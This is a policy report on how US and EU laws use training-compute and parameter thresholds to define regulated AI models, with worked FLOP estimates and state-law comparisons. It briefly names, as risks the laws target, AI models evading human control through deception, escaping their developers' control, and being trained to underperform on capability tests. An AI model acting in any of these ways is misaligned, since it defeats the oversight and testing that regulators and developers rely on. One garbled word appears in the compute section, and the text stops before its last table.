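# Compute and Parameter Thresholds for Defining Dual-Use Foundation Models, and the Risky Systems They Miss

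## Parameters, training compute and why laws count them

A compute threshold applies a law to any AI model whose training took more than a set amount of arithmetic. A parameter threshold works the same way but counts the numbers stored inside the model. Governments began adopting such thresholds in 2023 because they wanted to impose duties on the few most dangerous models without burdening everyone else, and they could count a model's size.

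The US executive order of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general model that could perform well at tasks posing serious risks to security or public safety. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, repeats the order's requirement that such a model have "at least tens of billions of parameters". The order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These three thresholds cover different models because of what each one counts.

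### Parameters, tokens and operations

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts these numbers little by little. For a language model, the training data is mostly text, which the developer splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, then the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. Large models go through this process trillions of times.

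One addition or one multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them over the whole run. The abbreviation is easily confused with the one chip makers use for speed, which is measured in operations per second. An NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, and Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore occupy about 530,000 such chips for a week, or 53,000 for ten weeks, with the same total compute at a tenth of the speed. The executive order had a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters, set in operations per second, which applied to anyone who owned enough hardware, regardless of how they used it.

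The total follows from the size of the model and the amount of data by a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the factor of 6, and an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains it. For each token, the forward pass multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the training program calculates how to change the parameters. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters and how it depends on the numbers that came from the layer before. The második result lets the calculation continue backward. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so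 the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

When the parameter or token count is secret, an outsider can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. That share is usually a guess. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, says on its method page, *Estimation*, that large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak.

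### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The rule in this form assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. Many large recent models are instead mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small routing network that picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, so it needs as much memory as a dense 47-billion-parameter model but only as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter one.

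The active count is therefore the number to use in the rule for training compute, as Epoch AI does. Developers have made the total count much larger than the active count. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 384 experts per layer and routes each token to eight of them. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports small-scale experiments in which the model's predictions kept improving as experts were added and the active parameters were held fixed. With 48 experts for every active one, training took 1.69 times less compute to reach the same quality of prediction than with eight for every active one. Extra parameters can therefore improve a model while barely increasing the count of operations.

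The table applies the rule to Kimi K2 and to three dense models from Meta, whose sizes and token counts come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | "Tens of billions of parameters" | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | below | below | below |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | above | below | below |
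| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | above | below |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | above | below | below |

Three of the four models meet the parameter test, one crosses the European compute threshold and none comes near the American one. The models also rank differently by parameters than by compute. Kimi K2 has by far the most parameters, but its training took less than half the compute of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and about a thirteenth that of the largest Llama. If Kimi K2 had used all its parameters on every token, the rule would put its training compute at 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just short of the American threshold.

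A parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, as having 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Such a model would pass 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens of training but would need about 160 trillion to pass 10^26. The parameter count itself also depends on which parameters are included. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the model has 552 billion "backbone" parameters and 196 billion more in a kind of lookup memory, and that it activates 8 billion per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing. The model's size can therefore be reported in several ways, though all of the totals are well above "tens of billions".

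### How exact the count is

The 6 × parameters × tokens rule leaves out some computation, chiefly part of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in its context. This computation grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues omitted it because it was small for the models they studied, whose contexts ran to about a thousand tokens. Contexts are now far longer. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) puts the 8-billion-parameter Llama at 9.46 × 10^23 FLOP, about 30% above the simple rule. For Qwen2.5-32B, a dense Chinese model with 32 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, it gives 1.29 × 10^25, while the rule gives 3.5 × 10^24. These two figures fall on opposite sides of the European line. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the higher figure counts attention over the model's full context window for every token, though most training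 text does not fill that window.

Industry and regulators have therefore written conventions to make compute figures comparable. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, recommends counting all operations equally, regardless of numerical precision, and excluding discarded versions of a model and calculations repeated only to save memory. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either the hardware method or a count based on the model's design, and allow an error of 30%. Heim and Koessler did not consider such details critical because the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute grows by 30% in a little over two months.

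When a model is close to a threshold, the details of the count decide whether it crosses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the European threshold of 10^25. That figure covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data by tasks such as predicting the next word. The European count also includes post-training, the later training, such as reinforcement learning, that teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that post-training usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general model. V4-Pro would cross the threshold if its post-training took more than about 3%.

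Three more terms describe ways that capability can spread or grow without a developer doing its own large training run. Distillation is training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Inference compute is the computing a trained model uses when it runs. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

### How size came to stand for capability

Regulators had a reason to think that bigger models were more capable. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained a wide range of language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell along a power law as parameters, data or compute increased. Doubling the parameters cut loss by about 5% when data and compute were not limiting factors. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut it by about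 11%. Details such as whether the network was deep or wide hardly mattered. These patterns became known as scaling laws, and they let developers forecast a model's loss before training it.

The 2020 paper also advised developers to put most of any extra compute into more parameters and rather little into more data. That advice turned out to be wrong. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind modelled loss as a sum of three terms:

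loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted from experiments. The first term is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. For a fixed compute budget of 6 × N × D, the best model balances the last two terms, and the large models of the day had far too little data for their size. The DeepMind team tested this by comparing Gopher with Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size but used nearly the same compute, and Chinchilla was clearly the better model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* puts their training compute at 5.46 × 10^23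 and 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP, respectively.

This weakened the case for using parameter count as a measure, and the executive order's "tens of billions" of parameters came a year and a half later. Compute remained a better measure because it reflects the amount of training data as well as the size of the model. Developers have since trained models on far more than Chinchilla's 19 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than the scaling laws recommend for the training budget, because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run and performs better than other models with the same running cost. A parameter threshold does not measure that additional training.

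The largest run in the 2020 paper used roughly 10^21 FLOP by the rule above, a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold. The trend continued at larger scales, and Meta reported in 2024 that its 405-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, beat smaller models in the same family, as the scaling laws had led it to expect. But scaling laws forecast loss, while regulators are concerned with danger. Heim and Koessler connect the two by arguing that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, though they call compute "an imperfect proxy for risk". Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, accepts that scale has brought large gains but doubts that compute is a reliable guide to capability and risk, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

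### Harmless models caught, dangerous models missed

A threshold based on an imperfect proxy can catch a harmless model, whose developer then pays for tests and reports that protect nobody, or miss a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler call a threshold overinclusive if it is too low and underinclusive if it is too high. Hooker, writing in 2024, calls a threshold that is too high "decorative". At that time, no model in use met the American threshold and only a handful met the European one.

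Lowering a compute threshold misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. If the European threshold fell from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, it would cover the 70-billion-parameter Llama and Kimi K2 but not the 8-billion-parameter Llama. At 5 × 10^23 it would also cover that model and Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop and which *UberWeb* (2026) puts at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. These figures don't show whether any of the models is dangerous. No threshold can separate harmless models from dangerous ones of the same size, so only a measure that tracks danger more closely could reduce both errors at once.

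Missing a risky model is also harder to correct than catching a harmless one. A regulator can lift the duties on a harmless model once tests show they are unnecessary. A missed model may cause harm before anyone examines it, and if it is open-weight, its developer cannot recall the copies.

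## How laws define a regulated model by its size

A law that applies only to models above a certain size does not cover smaller models, however dangerous they are. Most of the threshold laws written since 2023 work this way, including the US executive order that defined dual-use foundation models and the three state laws that came after it. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which lets regulators add a model below the threshold.

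### The five conditions in the 2023 order

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Under the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets five conditions:

- it "is trained on broad data";
- it "generally uses self-supervision";
- it "contains at least tens of billions of parameters";
- it "is applicable across a wide range of contexts";
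- it performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order does not define "broad data", but the phrase fits a model trained on much of the public web and not one trained only on protein sequences. Self-supervision means that the right answers come from the training data itself, as when a language model predicts the next word of an existing text. The word "generally" allows for models that also go through other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning. The wide applicability condition overlaps with the broad data condition but concerns what people can use the model for, so it excludes a chess program or a tool that only analyzes X-rays.

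The parameter condition is imprecise. "Tens of billions" starts at 20 billion if the plural is read literally and at 10 billion if it is read loosely, so a model with 14 billion parameters might or might not meet the condition. The order also does not distinguish total from active parameters. Mixtral 8x7B clearly meets the condition if all 47 billion of its parameters count, but may not if only the 13 billion active ones do.

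The last condition concerns danger. The order gives three examples, any one of which is enough: making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. Other serious risks also count. The phrase "could be easily modified" extends the condition to a model that is harmless on release but that a user could easily retrain to be dangerous. Safeguards do not exempt a model, so one that refuses questions about nerve agents still counts as dangerous if it could answer them without its safeguards. Part of the condition was written for models that did not yet exist, and in 2024 NTIA still called the evasion of human control an "as-yet speculative" risk.

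### The effect of "and"

The order joins the five conditions with "and", so a model has to meet all of them. A model with 8 billion parameters that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent would meet the danger condition, but it has too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model under the order. A small model that designs viruses would also fail the parameter condition, and probably the conditions on broad data and wide applicability.

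The definition's danger condition already excludes harmless models, which is what a size condition normally does. Every model that meets the other four conditions is therefore dangerous, so the only additional models the parameter condition excludes are small, dangerous ones.

Still, the size condition let a company with a 7-billion-parameter model know that the model was outside the definition without running expensive tests of its knowledge of weapons. In 2023 it was also reasonable to expect that such a small model would do badly on those tests. But the condition depends on that expectation, and the order has no provision for a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

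NTIA adopted the order's definition, including the parameter condition, in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It used "foundation model" as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model" and "open foundation model" for one whose weights the public can download. NTIA acknowledged that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without requiring tens of billions of parameters, and that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities. Under the report's definitions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was not an open foundation model, though anyone could download it. This cutoff is awkward for a study of open weights because small models are the ones that most people can run and modify on their own machines.

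### The reporting trigger

A separate part of the order attached duties to this definition. It required companies to report to the federal government if they were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or intended to. They had to describe their training plans and the security around them, state who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. This part of the order did not prohibit anyone from training or releasing a model.

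The order told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions under which a model came under these reporting duties. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of the general one. This interim test used none of the five conditions in the definition, so it did not depend on how many parameters a model had or whether it was dangerous.

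The definition and the interim test could therefore produce opposite results. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released while the order was in force, easily met the definition's size condition, but its training compute was well short of 10^26 operations, so the interim test did not require a report. A genome model with 2 billion parameters, trained using 10^24 operations, would have triggered a report despite failing the definition on parameters and probably on breadth of data. The order does not explain how such a model could be a "potential dual-use foundation model". The most natural reading is that the interim test replaced the definition for reporting purposes.

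Another provision told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Secretary decided otherwise, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster at a single site with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that minimum capacity would finish 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in three to six weeks at the 30 to 50% of peak that large runs typically achieve. This definition also left a gap, because a model had to meet both conditions and a customer could have split the same run among several smaller sites.

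President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the definition and reporting duties lapsed with it. The 10^26 threshold remained briefly in an export regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department had issued earlier that month. The rule would have required a license to send the weights of a closed model abroad if its training took more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted weights the developer had published. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

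### California: training cost, then revenue

California's legislature passed its own bill, SB 1047, in 2024, with thresholds for both compute and cost. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Developers were to estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on additional data, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

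The cost condition would have mattered more as chips improved. At 40% of peak speed, NVIDIA's A100 chips need about 223 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, so the run costs more than $100 million if an A100 rents for more than about 45 cents an hour. A chip three times as fast would have to rent for more than about $1.35 an hour for the run to exceed that amount. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of a run of 10^26 operations eventually falls below $100 million, and the dollar figure then determines which models are covered. A state agency could have reset the compute figure from 2027, but the bill let the dollar figure change only with inflation.

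SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed heavy duties on developers of models that met this definition. Under the bill, a developer had to write a safety protocol before training a model, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. The developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

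A year later, California adopted a much lighter law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) reports. Under the definition now in force, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

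SB 53 keeps the 2023 order's conditions on breadth of data and breadth of use, but drops the parameter count and the danger condition. Danger now matters at a later stage, because developers who are covered must assess "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of its developer or user. These categories closely resemble the order's three examples, but they don't affect which models SB 53 covers, so it includes harmless models above 10^26 operations and misses dangerous ones below that threshold.

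SB 53 also sorts developers by revenue, defining a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set this figure at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the changes the bill's backers accepted to answer opposition. They also dropped independent audits, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can now only recommend that the legislature make changes.

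Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model that gives details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

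The revenue test counts only the previous year's sales. A new company could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and release it before earning anything. The company would have to publish the model's languages and intended uses, but not an assessment of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. It repealed and replaced the old provisions, so descriptions of the act from 2025 are out of date. *The new frontier*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how the amendment brought New York into line with California after the two states had begun with quite different definitions, duties and penalties.

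The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the replacement text. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California, the same $500 million tier and nearly the same description of catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its running costs. The Act does not apply to accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research, whatever the size of the model. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

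Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the 10^26 and $500 million figures and New York's 72-hour deadline. It also requires large frontier developers to have a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the first of its kind in the United States. Disclosure statements are due from January 1, 2027, and the audits and published risk frameworks from January 1, 2028.

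Revenue affects enforcement even more than it affects duties. In both New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. They run up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report a critical safety incident, but these penalties do not apply if it fails to do so.

The three state laws rely on voluntary action for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models, but do not require it. The duties also apply to particular models, so a company that has trained one frontier model does not have to publish a risk assessment for its smaller models, even if one of them is better at finding software vulnerabilities.

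SB 53's threshold remains the law, but federal and state proposals could change the rules. Members of both parties in Washington have circulated a draft Great American AI Act, which would override for three years state laws on the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it. California may instead tighten its rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of November 18, sets out recommendations for baseline safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow and for a state power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

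### Europe's presumption

The American thresholds alone determine which models are covered. In California, a foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Its developer cannot avoid the law by proving that the model is harmless, and officials cannot apply the law to a model below the threshold by proving that it is dangerous. The European threshold of 10^25 instead creates a presumption, which determines who has the burden of proof.

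The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The underlying test is therefore capability, but the Act presumes that a model meets it once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the model stays in the class.

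The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for that decision. Three are measures of size: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which can also be indicated by cost, time or energy use. Two concern what the model can do, namely the kinds of input and output it handles and its results in benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The last two are its number of registered end users and its effect on the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

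DeepSeek's V4-Pro used slightly less compute in pre-training than the European threshold. If post-training did not add enough to cross it, DeepSeek had no duty to notify the Commission, which could still designate the model based on its test results. The same model is at about a tenth of California's threshold, and the law there would have to change to cover it.

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, images or video. The US order's biological threshold is also 10^23 but serves an unrelated purpose. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, trained with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, exceeds the Commission's threshold, so the Commission could in principle designate a dangerous model of that size. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside these rules, however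 dangerous it was, because it does not perform a wide range of tasks.

The presumption also gives regulators more work. Under the American laws they need only an operation count, whereas a European designation requires evidence about a model that its developer may never have reported. The Commission must then learn of a small dangerous model from its own monitoring, the scientific panel or the press. Annex XIII makes up for a threshold that is too high only to the extent that the Commission uses it.

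Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 but kept the threshold. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, describes the changes as simplification measures that keep the main provisions. Rijo still gave the figure as 10^25 in October. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that same month, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Some parts, including the duties on general-purpose models, already apply.

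### The definitions side by side

The table gives each definition as it stood in December 2026, or in its final form if it is no longer in force or never took effect.

| Law | Measure | Number | Added conditions | Duties triggered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110: definition | Parameters | "At least tens of billions" | Broad data, self-supervision, wide applicability and dangerous performance, all required | None directly | Revoked January 2025 |
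| Executive Order 14110: interim reporting trigger | Training compute | Over 10^26, or over 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports on training, protection of weights and red-team results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US export rule for model weights | Training compute | Over 10^26 | Weights not published | Export license | Commerce Department announced rescission in May 2025; not enforced |
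| EU AI Act | Training compute | Over 10^25 | General-purpose model; provider can contest; Commission can designate smaller models under Annex XIII | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Training compute and cost | Over 10^26 and over $100 million | Lower figures for fine-tuning a covered model | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
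| California SB 53 | Training compute; revenue for the upper tier | Over 10^26; over $500 million | Foundation model | All: model report, incident reports in 15 days. Large developers: risk framework and assessments | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute; revenue for the upper tier | Over 10^26; over $500 million | Foundation model; academic research exempt | As in California, with incident reports in 72 hours and a disclosure statement from large developers | Signed; in force from January 1, 2027 |
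| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute; revenue for the upper tier | Over 10^26; over $500 million | Foundation model | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Signed; in force from January 1, 2027, with audits and frameworks from 2028 |

The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds greatly affects how many models each law covers. Rijo cites Epoch AI's count of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, from 12 developers, and says far fewer were above 10^26. A smaller difference is that the European presumption mentions only floating-point operations, while the American laws also count integer operations, so a developer could not get under the American threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic.

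Under every compute-based law in the table, a developer can tell whether it will be covered before its model is finished. California and New York count a company as a frontier developer from the start of training if it intends to pass 10^26 operations, and the European duty to notify begins once the provider knows that its model will pass 10^25. No one could apply the danger condition in the 2023 order that early, because it depends on testing the model.

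## The case for training compute as a first filter

One of Heim and Koessler's six reasons for using compute thresholds is that developers can work out a model's training compute before they train it. They argue that compute is good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that no other measure available so early is better for this purpose. They do not claim that it measures danger well.

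### Six reasons

Compute, loss, capability and risk are correlated, but Heim and Koessler concede that the correlation is imperfect. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones until developers scaled them up further. Other abilities seem to arrive suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), a law journal article that Heim co-wrote, gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could barely add or multiply before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The harm a capable model does also depends on outside conditions, such as how many people want to misuse it and whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

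Sudden jumps in capability make compute a worse predictor of any particular ability, but they are also a reason to watch the largest models. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a model trained at a new scale may have dangerous abilities that its developer's tests fail to detect. Unlike a law that lists dangerous capabilities, a compute threshold also covers models whose dangers its drafters did not foresee.

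Compute is also a single number that a developer can easily calculate, either from the model's design or from hardware records. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's research centre, compared the two methods on models with enough published detail. The results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which matters only for models close to a threshold.

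A developer knows early how much compute a training run will use because a run that costs millions of dollars needs detailed planning. Erben and colleagues estimate that, one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, a developer can be reasonably certain that the run will cross a threshold. A law can therefore require the developer to protect the model against theft during training, before the finished model can be tested.

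Outsiders can check a model's reported training compute without seeing the developer's data or methods. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so their records show roughly how much computing each customer used. A regulator could also look for models that perform surprisingly well for their reported compute. These checks are only partly practical, because a developer may own its data centers or split a run among several cloud companies. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, and they expect full verification to be difficult without new laws or international agreements.

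A developer that evades a compute threshold by using less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. It could more easily evade a capability test by training the model to do badly on that test while keeping the underlying ability. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress rather than evasion. That distinction matters for judging a developer's honesty, but it doesn't change how dangerous a model below the threshold is.

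Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for an NVIDIA H100, which they called optimistic, and left out salaries and earlier experiments. A fixed threshold protects small developers less over time, because the computing that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $7 million after about seven years.

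### A trigger for closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler's central claim is that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. They would require a developer whose model crosses a compute threshold to notify the regulator, test the model for dangerous capabilities and assess its risks. The results would then determine which precautions the model needs. The law could require a few precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights, if the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

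Regulators in other fields already use filters of this kind. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a more thorough ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they pose, though a platform of that size is not necessarily harmful.

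The 2023 executive order fits this approach closely, since crossing 10^26 operations triggered only reporting duties. The AI Act goes further by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks. Heim and Koessler still considered it largely consistent with their view, because its codes of practice could make the required measures depend on test results and providers can contest the presumption. California's SB 1047 fits less well, because its shutdown requirement would have applied before anyone could test the model.

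Heim and Koessler think many other duties should not depend on compute at all. An AI system that screens job applicants can discriminate whatever its size, and even a small model can infringe copyright. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on governing AI models while they run, likewise accepts compute thresholds as "a useful pre-screen" at the training stage but finds that they do not govern what happens afterward.

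A compute filter leaves the models below its threshold unexamined. Erben and colleagues respond that the European Commission can designate a small, dangerous model without lowering the threshold for all the others. Officials in the American states have no such power, so this response does not apply there.

### Compute as evidence in court

Compute could also matter where no statute sets a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues begin with negligence, where a company's liability depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the harm. If a developer uses far more compute than anyone has before, it has reason to expect new abilities and would struggle to argue that harm from them was unforeseeable. Where a developer has publicly promised to match its security to its models' risks, a court could consider training compute when deciding how much security that promise required.

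Federal agencies must analyze the costs and benefits of major rules, and they could use training compute to help estimate how many models and companies a rule would affect. More speculatively, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the Food and Drug Administration could treat a large change in training compute as a sign that a medical AI product has changed enough to need another review.

In these cases compute would be one piece of evidence among several, so falling short of 10^26 operations would not by itself exempt a model trained with 9 × 10^25. But these are proposals for how courts and agencies might reason, and a judge could give compute little weight.

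### California's advice

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three positions on compute thresholds in the literature. Some researchers support well-designed thresholds; others, such as Hooker, reject them as poor proxies for risk; and a third group would use compute only together with more direct measures of risk.

California Governor Newsom asked for a report on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and a group of academics published it in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". It suggested that, if legislators use them at all, thresholds might work best as an inexpensive initial screen for developers that deserve more scrutiny. Its objections include that image, text and other kinds of models need very different amounts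 of compute, and that training compute does not reflect how widely people use a model.

SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, follows this advice only in part. Its main duties are reporting and assessment, which suit a first filter, but the only test it combines with compute is revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against general measures of company size, because a small company can build a very influential model and a huge company may only be experimenting with AI.

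### Why not count something else?

In 2024, Heim and Koessler rated 11 possible measures against the features they wanted a measure to have. The table gives their ratings for six. These ratings are their first-pass judgments, not measurements.

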